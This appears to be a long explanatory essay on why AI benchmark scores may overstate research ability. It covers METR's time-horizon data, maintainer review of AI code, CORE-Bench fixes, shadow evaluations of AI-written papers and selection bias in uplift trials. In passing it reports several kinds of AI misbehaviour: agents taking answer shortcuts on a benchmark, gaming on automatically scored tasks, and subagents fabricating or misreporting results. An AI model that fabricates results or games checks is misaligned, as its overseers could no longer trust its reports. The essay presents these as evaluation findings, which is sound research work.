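The error in a vaccination survey can be measured because official records show how many people were vaccinated. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, compared a very large survey of American Facebook users with these records from February to May 2021. The survey's estimate of the share of adults with a first COVID-19 dose was typically wrong by 12.8 percentage points. Its estimate of the change from one week to the next was typically wrong by only 0.7 points, because most of the error was the same in both weeks and cancelled out.

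But small errors in the same direction add up. Over the whole period, the official share rose from about 16% to 62%, while the survey's estimate rose from about 21% to 77%, so the survey's error grew from 5 points to 15. Someone using an AI benchmark to forecast several years ahead faces the same problem, even if the change from one model to the next looks about right.

### When the trend is wrong too

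The argument for trusting the slope fails if the gap between messy and tidy work widens. Suppose horizons on messy work start eight times shorter and double every 5 months, while horizons on tidy work double every 3.6 months. Messy work starts 15 months behind. Three years later, horizons on tidy work are 56 times longer, and messy work needs another 29 months to reach the level tidy work has reached by then. The gap could plausibly widen like this if companies put most of their training effort into verifiable tasks. Trends on the messier and tidier tasks within METR's own suite were similar, but this can't rule out a widening gap on work messier than anything in the suite.

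Changing the tasks can also alter the slope. When METR moved to a larger suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell, which makes the line between them steeper. METR acknowledges that the new tasks reflect a slightly different underlying trend. Errors in task length can have a similar effect. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in METR's guesses at those times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Kwa expects the effect on the long-run doubling time to be small, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000.

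Forecasts also go wrong when they extend to tasks longer than any in the suite. METR's January 2026 suite had only five tasks that take people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecast about months of work has to extrapolate far beyond that. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the data, found that four growth curves fit equally well. Its 95% interval for the date when horizons reach 125 years ran from mid-2031 to late 2033 under steady exponential growth, and from mid-2028 to early 2032 under one of the accelerating curves.

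Long tasks may also be a different kind of work from short ones. Kwa points out in the METR note that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR had no tasks with repeated human interaction to test which meaning is right.

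### From success rates to research speed

Even an unbiased average success rate is not a measure of research speed, because the parts of the work that AI leaves unchanged limit the gain. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the exact speed-up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that AI affects, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes 40% of the work ten times faster and the rest is unchanged, the work as a whole goes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, times as fast. If that 40% is the tidy part of research, scores on a benchmark of tidy tasks can keep rising with little effect on the overall speed. Making the tidy work a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 1.56 to 1.66. Making the messy 60% just one and a half times faster, with tidy work still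 at ten, raises it to about 2.3, but a benchmark without messy tasks can't detect that improvement.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Researchers may instead run many more experiments once AI makes them easier to run, and the value of those extra experiments is hard to predict.

Success rates also leave out the time researchers spend supervising an AI system and redoing failed work. Consider a task that takes a researcher an hour. The researcher hands it to an AI system, spends ten minutes on instructions and checking, and redoes the whole task if the system fails. At the 73% success rate from the filtered test, the task takes the researcher 26 minutes on average, a speed-up of 2.3. At the true rate of 50%, it takes 40 minutes, a speed-up of 1.5. If instructions and checking take half an hour instead, the speed-up is 1.3 at the filtered rate, but the researcher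 saves no time at the true rate.

Kwa points out in the METR note that to convert a time horizon into a research speed-up, METR would need data, such as screen recordings, on how long people spend prompting AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures are probably more complex and take more human work to fix. Some tasks, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, might not be worth handing to AI unless it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Automatically scored benchmarks probably leave out many of these tasks, since work that is hard for a person to check is often hard for a program to check too.

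## Comparisons of tidy and messy tasks within the same test suites

Researchers can test whether AI does worse on the kinds of work that filters remove by comparing the same models on tidier and messier tasks, or by scoring the same work in two ways.

### Sixteen signs of a messy task

Kwa and colleagues at METR made the first comparison of this kind in their 2025 time-horizon paper. They listed 16 features that tend to make real work harder than test tasks. These include limited resources, such as a fixed number of guesses, an environment that changes while the solver works, irreversible mistakes, and scoring rules that the instructions leave partly unstated. Two contractors and a researcher checked every HCAST and RE-Bench task against the list, and a task's messiness score is the number of features it has.

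The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Messier tasks also tend to take longer, so the team compared each task's success rate with the rate its length predicted. On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8%. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained.

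The team then split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. On tasks that take people less than an hour, the success rate rose by about 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. The rate stayed lower in the messier half but showed no sign of a plateau. Equal gains from a lower start could mean slightly faster progress, because in the logistic formula a rise from 10% to 50% requires a larger increase in time horizon than a rise from 30% to 70%. However, even the messier half was fairly tidy, with an average messiness score of 3.2.

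The 8% penalty may be too high for other models, because Kwa and colleagues chose features that seemed to cause problems for the AI systems of the time. They warn that the penalty may fit much older or newer systems less well.

People can also misjudge what makes a task hard for AI. In one HCAST task, the solver must find a fact in a folder of research papers. Researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. This is one task and one model, but it shows that making a task messier can slow people down but help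 AI.

### The level and the trend

The messiness results led to a dispute about which number METR should have publicised. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model in METR's chart succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR regards those tasks as closer to real work, so Witkin argues that the low success rate on them should have been the main result.

The 30% figure overstates the effect of messiness, because the messier half also contains more of the long tasks. But Witkin is right about the level of ability, because most of METR's tasks are tidy.

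METR argues in its defence that long-range forecasts depend much more on the trend than on the starting time horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and calculate that, if horizons double every 218 days, AI will reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, AI would reach that point 0.6 years later. If doubling took twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

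Witkin replies that the errors differ between tasks, so they could distort the trend too. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in METR's suite, 11 have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He also suspects that people with the right expertise would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, METR has overstated the length of its long tasks in particular, and real progress is slower than its graph suggests.

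In the comments under his Transformer article, Witkin went further and said the graph shouldn't change anyone's views at all. A reader objected that it clearly contains some information, and mentioned METR's finding of similar trends outside software. Witkin answered that the benchmarks behind that finding share many of the same flaws, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them.

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 gives some idea of how much the choice of tasks affects the trend. On mostly the same models, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old suite to 131 days with the new one. This drop of about a fifth matters for forecasts, but it is much smaller than the disagreement between METR and Witkin. The two suites share many tasks, so a completely new set might change the trend more.

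### Contractors, maintainers and the human clock

Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 issues from METR's own code repository. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers on these issues. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but much worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

The easiest issue for the maintainers, adding simple comments to ten files, took them about five minutes. A contractor needed 93 minutes, and the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. Contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew them but struggled with the larger context of the codebase.

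*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* concludes from this check that METR should compare AI with people who already know the code, because most programmers know the code they work on. METR tries to limit the problem by choosing tasks that need little background, but the paper argues that this makes the tasks less like real programming. Witkin sees the same figures as evidence that METR's human completion times, and therefore its time horizons, are too long.

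How inflated the estimates are depends on whether newcomers lose a fixed amount of time or an amount proportional to the length of the task. METR published maintainer and contractor times for four pieces of work. Maintainers took 5 minutes on three of them and 20 on the fourth, while contractors took between 69 and 113. The contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more each time, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent finding their way around than a constant ratio.

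The two assumptions give very different results for long tasks. Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours, measured in contractors' time. If maintainers are always 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, the model's horizon in maintainers' time is between 27 and 96 minutes. If contractors instead take about 80 minutes longer on each task, whatever its length, the horizon is 6 hours and 40 minutes.

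A second small check also suggests that being new to a codebase adds a fixed amount of time to each task. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes from open-source Python projects. Annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR then had newcomers to the code try six of them. The four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes took between 8 and 84 minutes, while the two estimated at one to four hours took two to three hours, within the estimated range.

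If newcomers lose most of their time at the start, METR's method overstates the length of short tasks more than that of long ones. Progress measured in maintainers' time would then be faster than on METR's graph, the opposite of what Witkin predicted. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, using the annotators' time estimates, compared with every 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the SWE-bench Verified trend is too steep because the annotators underestimated how long the easy fixes take.

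These checks cover only ten pieces of work, none longer than a few hours. Someone joining a project that lasts months might lose far more than 80 minutes. But the trend remains even on assumptions that favour Witkin. Horizons doubled almost 12 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes). If METR had overstated the length of its long tasks eighteenfold and its shortest ones not at all, about four of those doublings would disappear, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to between ten and eleven. That would delay forecasts by years, but the remaining trend is hard to reconcile with the view that the graph contains no information.

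### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

METR has also kept the tasks the same and changed the scoring. Its *Research Update*, from August 2025, used 18 issues from METR's trial of how AI affects experienced developers. The issues came from two large open-source projects and had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to resolve them, and 38% of its solutions passed the original developers' tests, which the agent never saw.

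METR staff then read one solution for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it into its main code without substantial further work. None was ready, and every solution had at least three of five kinds of fault, such as missing documentation, too few tests or code that was hard to maintain.

Only four of the 15 solutions had passed the developers' tests, so the study is weak evidence about code that passes. If half of all passing solutions were good enough to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time. The rejected code also had some value, since METR estimated that the four passing solutions needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, about a third of the time a maintainer would need to do the whole job.

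A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had the projects' own maintainers review the code instead of METR's staff. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The pull requests covered 95 issues and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

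Reviewers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Acceptance was on average 35 percentage points lower than the pass rate on automatic tests before this correction, and 24 points lower after it. Even with the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests.

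METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. But each model had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults, so the 24-point gap isn't a fixed limit on what the models can do. It shows how much a reader would overestimate a model by assuming that a 60% benchmark score means maintainers would accept 60% of its work.

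Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed AI changes, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid solution on only one issue. But the issues came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for overly strict tests, and less carefully checked benchmarks may have more of them.

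### Whether newer models have closed the gap

In METR's study, pass rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates. METR treats this as weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than pass rates.

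The blog Entropic Thoughts fitted several curves to the acceptance rates, found that a flat line predicted them best, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and a flat acceptance rate can hide progress. For example, Claude Opus 4's code was accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. A commenter in *Are LLMs not getting better?* said that the data end just before Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which most people considered a noticeable improvement.

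Newer models have been tested on FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build the benchmark's 150 tasks, and a solution passes only if it has no faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on the 100 hardest tasks, with a score of 54.6.

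This score combines hidden tests with a weighted measure of code quality, so it is not an acceptance rate. The 100 tasks are also the hardest two thirds of the set, which lowers scores. Opus 5.5 could clearly improve on these tasks, but we can't tell from its score whether the 24-point gap has narrowed.

### CORE-Bench with other papers

Another way to check a score is to take the tasks from a different source. Nadgir and colleagues did this for CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results. They first read the records of agents' attempts at the hardest level and found faults that could bias scores in both directions. Fifteen errors in the tasks, such as wrong reference answers, could make a good agent fail. On another 20 tasks, an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from results already saved in the files.

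The team corrected these problems and added new tasks, bringing the revised version to 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and several others missed only one. High scores on the original benchmark had therefore not depended on the shortcuts.

The team then tested 12 agents on 19 tasks, mostly from fields that the original benchmark didn't cover. Ten were from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. The agents averaged 94% on the revised version and 91% on these 19 tasks. Each of the 19 tasks is worth about five points, so a three-point drop could easily be chance.

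But the 19 tasks were also heavily selected. The team started with 30, removed 12 and added 6 after a first check of the agents' work, then dropped 5 more while examining tasks that agents had got wrong. Searching for errors among the failures tends to raise scores, because faulty tasks that agents passed are more likely to stay in. If the 5 dropped tasks had stayed and every agent had failed them, the average would have been 72%. This is a lower limit, because errors in the tasks probably caused some of the failures.

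Changing the agent's software affected scores much more than changing the field did. GPT-5.4, at its medium reasoning setting, solved 95% of the revised benchmark with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, but only 51% with CORE-Agent, an open-source alternative. A comparison of tidy and messy tasks can therefore be very misleading if the software also changes.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised study on papers that did not have to be confirmed as reproducible first. Ten of the 20 papers had won awards at machine-learning conferences, and ten were social science papers from the Institute for Replication, which checks published findings. Five of the study's authors tried to reproduce one result from each paper they received, in 25 sessions with an AI agent and 25 without. The sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it. The true difference is probably larger,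 because five sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none with AI did.

The agent completed 19 of its 25 sessions (76%) without human help after the initial setup. The same model in the same software had solved 97% of the revised benchmark and all 19 tasks from the other fields. Unlike those scores, the 76% is not an accuracy rate, because the team had no verified answers for the 20 papers. The instructions also told the agent to ask for help when stuck after two or three attempts, so it may have needed help less often than the figure suggests.

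The agents therefore performed almost as well in a different academic field. They may have performed worse when the team stopped requiring papers to be reproducible, as one would expect if CORE-Bench's original rule had made the work easier. The study is too small to estimate the size of any drop.

### Tasks that no suite contains

All these comparisons use tasks that had already passed some filter. METR's 18 issues all came with tests written by the original developers, and METR notes that such issues may be more clearly defined than most. Epoch AI explains that the designers of SWE-bench Verified kept only merged changes that also modified the project's tests. A bug that developers argued about for months and never fixed can't appear in it, however the solutions are scored. In the CORE-Bench study, the code for the 20 papers still had to use Python or R and run in less than 45 minutes.

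The gap between tidy and messy tasks within a suite is a poor guide to performance on work outside it, as the messiness scores show. If each point lowers success by 8%, then success at writing a research paper, which scores 9 to 15 points, should be between 47% and 96% lower than on METR's average task. That range is too wide to be useful, and it holds only if a line fitted to tasks with scores of 8 or less continues up to 15.

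METR's 2025 task suite lacked some features of research entirely. None of its tasks required working with another person or AI system, so comparing the messier half with the tidier half couldn't show how collaboration affects success.

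## Tests on open-ended research without automatic scoring

An open-ended task has no fixed metric, so an expert has to judge the result. A few teams have tested AI on open-ended research directly, but with very small samples and expensive grading.

### Letting a conference decide

One way to grade an AI-written paper is to submit it to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attempts. The company Sakana submitted three manuscripts by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, got a paper by its system Zochi into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

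Whether a conference accepts a paper depends partly on luck. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has run two experiments in which two committees separately reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Blind review also allows a new kind of selection, because AI-written papers are cheap to produce and a developer can submit many but report only those accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. Readers who hear only about that acceptance can't distinguish the developer's system from one whose papers are nearly always accepted.

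### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues developed a different test called a shadow evaluation. An AI agent tries to answer the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, without seeing the authors' methods or findings. It then writes its own paper, which the original authors grade as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

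The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, by a group including David Africa at the UK AI Security Institute, is about the "personas" of language models. The group studied whether it could measure and control traits such as cheerfulness as positions in a "trait space" by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

The second, from a group including Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, is about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change in harmless ways, and it had to do this without knowing the right answers for the new data. The method also had to rely on a feature unique to this type of model.

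Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it running). Each had $3,000 of API credit to pay for running the model, further credit for GPUs, a virtual machine and full web access. The original authors helped set these budgets at a level they considered sufficient. Each agent could send its drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that was given only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form.

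The agents originally had five days. Both submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rated a weak reject, with notes on what they would do with more time, so the team gave them a sixth day. The team also worked around a bug in OpenClaw and asked for more readable versions of both papers. All three interventions helped the agents, but none involved advice on the research question.

### Two rejections

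| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen agreed from experience that these particular signals don't work, but called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's outputs. The alarm beat two established methods on artificially altered data, but Viet Nguyen found it nearly identical to earlier published work. On real data, its AUROC (how well an alarm separates harmful from harmless changes, with 0.5 equal to guessing) fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

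The Personas agent studied five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Africa saw no principled reason for choosing these five, and the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. The agent trained models on text typical of each trait and measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which could make its control over the trait look better than it was. Africa did find one result significant. Other researchers had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not.

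The engineering went far better than the research. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, used hundreds of GPU hours, and repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical problem they couldn't solve themselves. Before the runs, nine of the 11 coauthors who answered a question about likely failures had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Estimates of the chance that an agent would earn at least a weak accept ranged from 10% or less to 95%, with a median of 30%.

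The team found no significant cheating in the logs, whereas gaming is common on automatically scored tasks. Both agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and each time the main agent caught the error.

### Where the six days went

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons for the failures.

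The agents had poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and treated failure on those data sets as decisive. They also lacked creativity once their first ideas had failed. Both groups of original authors thought the early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. But after negative reviews, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Their self-reviews never recommended acceptance.

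The agents rarely abandoned a dead end, though a researcher can do that even without a new idea. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours and didn't change course in the remaining hundred-plus hours. It could have handed the problem to a subagent whose context didn't include the failed attempts, but the agents seldom used subagents this way.

The agents also managed their resources badly. The Personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. It used just over a third of its API budget, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. Finally, both agents drifted from their instructions. Their papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected both without review, and only one agent used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool.

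These explanations involve interpretation, and the coauthors disagree about some of it. Some think the agents committed to a belief too early, which is a different fault from lacking creativity. The test may also have contributed, since it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. An agent without a positive result therefore had good reason to write up a negative one.

The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One wrote that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that no useful signal exists, which was Viet Nguyen's main criticism. The agents saw these objections in long lists alongside minor ones and gave both similar weight.

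If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal, and open-ended work might then improve as quickly as verifiable work has. These two papers can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The most lenient of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

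### The repeat with another model

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. If the agent stopped early, the software got a new AI review of the draft and set the agent to work again.

Most of the same faults returned. The experiments were too small to support firm conclusions, the paper made no new contribution, and the figures were badly formatted. The agent did find and use a real data set whose distribution had shifted, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. This agent's budgeting problem was the reverse of the earlier one. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper.

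The repeat changed both the model and the scaffold, so a success would not have shown which change was responsible. A similar failure is easier to interpret because it makes a fault specific to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 a less likely explanation, though both scaffolds could still be poor at managing a week of research. The published expert scores cover only the two Opus papers, so the evidence for the repeat comes from the team's own assessment.

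### How much two papers can show

If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, two attempts would still both fail a quarter of the time. By the usual 95% standard, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The scores are more informative than the number of failures, since neither paper came close to acceptance.

The graders were coauthors of the shadow-evaluation study. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Members of the study's core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into runaway superintelligence soon, and they acknowledge that this could affect how they designed the test and read the logs. To guard against this, they brought in coauthors with other views and released the reviews of both papers, along with the detailed logs for Personas. They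 held back the detailed TabPFN logs and the agent's TabPFN paper because the original TabPFN study was not yet public. The grading seems less open to this bias than the five explanations, because the reviewers' main complaints concern specific faults, which other experts can check in the Personas paper.

The study had no human comparison group. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time, and a person given six days and $3,000 might also have written a paper that was rejected. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra time would have helped, because the Opus agents left so much of their budget unspent and the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. That is a reasonable argument about these agents, but it doesn't show whether people would have done better under the same limits.

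The choice of papers may also bias a shadow evaluation. The team picked questions typical of leading conferences and warns that agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity. The evaluation may therefore understate AI's ability on research as a whole, just as a benchmark of tidy tasks may overstate it. Nobody knows how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving fixed metrics. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the results, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid gains on verifiable goals such as efficiency, but don't think these alone would lead to explosive progress. AI can also speed up research without writing whole papers, so the two rejections are compatible with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

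The models tested are also no longer current, as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have since come out. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. In pilot runs on the same two questions, Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the original authors. Quality therefore depended a good deal on how much the model reasoned, and newer models may do noticeably better.

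### METR's November 2026 update

METR's November 2026 update relaxed two filters in its own testing by adding longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues warn in its title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

On tasks with checkable answers, the time horizon is still growing exponentially. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that it doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). This doesn't necessarily mean that progress has accelerated since METR's previous suite, because the estimate depends heavily on the starting date. On that suite, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 but 89 days for models released since 2024.

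Adding long tasks makes estimates for strong models more precise. When METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But more tasks of the same kind can't show whether the result carries over to work that needs judgment, so METR added two kinds of task that require it.

In one test, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers score the design, and they are well placed to judge it because they design such evaluations themselves. In the other test, a model scores philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that models did worse at this than people.

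Press accounts of the evaluation-design results are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America's two statements could both be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful. Faisal's account conflicts with the rating for Opus 5.5, unless Faisal counts a borderline result as a failure. On either account, the models were at best marginal at this task in late 2026, though they have improved over the past year if the ratings are right.

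Such ratings are a poor basis for a forecast because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit, so it can't be converted into a doubling time or compared with growth in the time horizon. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The same imbalance affects METR's pre-release tests of models. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a test of conceptual reasoning and Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it already knew about earlier models and trends. METR (2026) later concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR was less sure about research as a whole, and said only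 that full automation seemed unlikely.

### Lifting one filter at a time

Tests on open-ended research differ from benchmarks in several ways at once, so their low scores don't necessarily show the true level of ability, and automatic scoring may not be what makes benchmark scores higher. A shadow evaluation lasts six days, while a typical benchmark task lasts hours. The two also differ in the grader, the scaffold, the subject and the agent's freedom to choose its data. OpenAI's own comparison has a similar problem. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were both easier and more verifiable, so either difference could explain the gap.

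In the shadow evaluations, the same agent, using the same scaffold over the same six days, succeeded at the engineering but failed at the research, so neither the project's length nor the scaffold can have prevented all useful work. This suggests that the main difficulty was the kind of work, at least for the failures of judgment, creativity and backtracking. Forgotten instructions and badly managed budgets look more like problems of length, and a better scaffold might fix them.

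A clearer answer requires tests that change one thing at a time. METR did this on a small scale when it replaced its tasks and its testing software in January. It ran OpenAI's o3 on the old and new tasks in both the old software, Vivaria, and the new software, Inspect. The table gives o3's time horizon in minutes.

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 94 | 78 |
| Enlarged suite | 116 | 119 |

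The estimate rose from 94 to 119 minutes when both the tasks and the software changed, so those two results alone can't show which change caused the rise. The other two results suggest that it was the tasks. The new tasks raised the estimate by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect, while the new software lowered it by 17% on the original tasks and raised it by 3% on the enlarged suite. Each estimate has an interval from roughly half to nearly twice its value, so these differences could be noise, but testing both sets of tasks in both software systems is the right way to separate the two effects.

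The same approach would work for research filters. Testers could turn the TabPFN question into a series of tasks, keeping the model, scaffold and budget fixed:

- In the base version, the agent has eight hours, clean data sets and a fixed measure of success, and a program scores the result.
- To test the effect of automatic scoring, experts grade the same outputs that the program scored. This needs no new runs.
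- To test the effect of clean data, the agent has to find and prepare its own data sets.
- To test the effect of length, the agent has six days instead of eight hours, and a larger project to match.
- To test the effect of a fixed goal, the agent gets only the research question and decides for itself what would count as an answer.

The last version has no metric, so a program can't score it. Its expert grades should be compared with the base version's expert grades, not its automatic scores. The experts should not know which version they are grading. Including a few human-written papers among the outputs would show how strict the experts are. METR's study of code reviews similarly included changes that projects had already accepted.

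Filters may also interact, so lifting each one separately from the base version isn't enough. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of short tasks with clean data, on 60% if the tasks are long, on 60% if the data are messy, and on only 10% if both are true. Lifting either filter alone lowers success by 20 points, so the two separate effects would explain only 40 of the 70 points lost when both are lifted. Starting instead from the long, messy tasks, either shortening them or cleaning their data raises success by 50 points. Averaging the two measurements gives each filter 35 points, which accounts for the whole drop. Testers therefore also need to run the combinations, of which there are 16 for four filters that can each be on or off.

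Cost is the main obstacle. A tester would need about 97 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 40%. Each shadow evaluation allowed $3,000 for API credit, so comparing two versions at that rate would cost up to about $580,000, before paying for GPUs or experts. Using the same questions in both versions and grading on a scale instead of pass or fail would reduce the number of runs needed. The effects of automatic scoring and clean data are the cheapest to measure, because testers can study both on tasks that take hours instead of days.

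## Randomised trials of people working with AI

Most of the tests described so far measure what an AI system can do alone. Researchers usually work alongside AI, so some trials measure uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with an AI system than without it, or than with an older one. In a randomised trial, the experimenters randomly choose which participants get the AI or which tasks participants may use it on.

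### What a coin flip can't fix

If developers used AI only on tasks where it looked promising, those tasks would differ from the rest. They might be easier, for example, and so take less time even if the AI contributed nothing. A coin flip to decide whether to use AI on each task avoids this problem, because the tasks done with and without AI then have the same mix on average. Any consistent difference in time must therefore come from the AI.

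But randomisation only affects tasks that someone has entered in the trial, so it doesn't remove the bias from how those tasks were selected. Let *U* be the share of working time that AI saves on a task, and let *S* be 1 if the task enters the trial and 0 if it doesn't. The trial estimates E[*U* | *S* = 1], and the selection bias is Cov(*S*, *U*) / P(*S* = 1), the same formula as for a benchmark.

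Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves half the time on two of them and nothing on the other eight. The average saving is 10%. If the developer enters only those eight in a trial, the trial will show no saving, even if it is run perfectly.

### METR's 2025 trial

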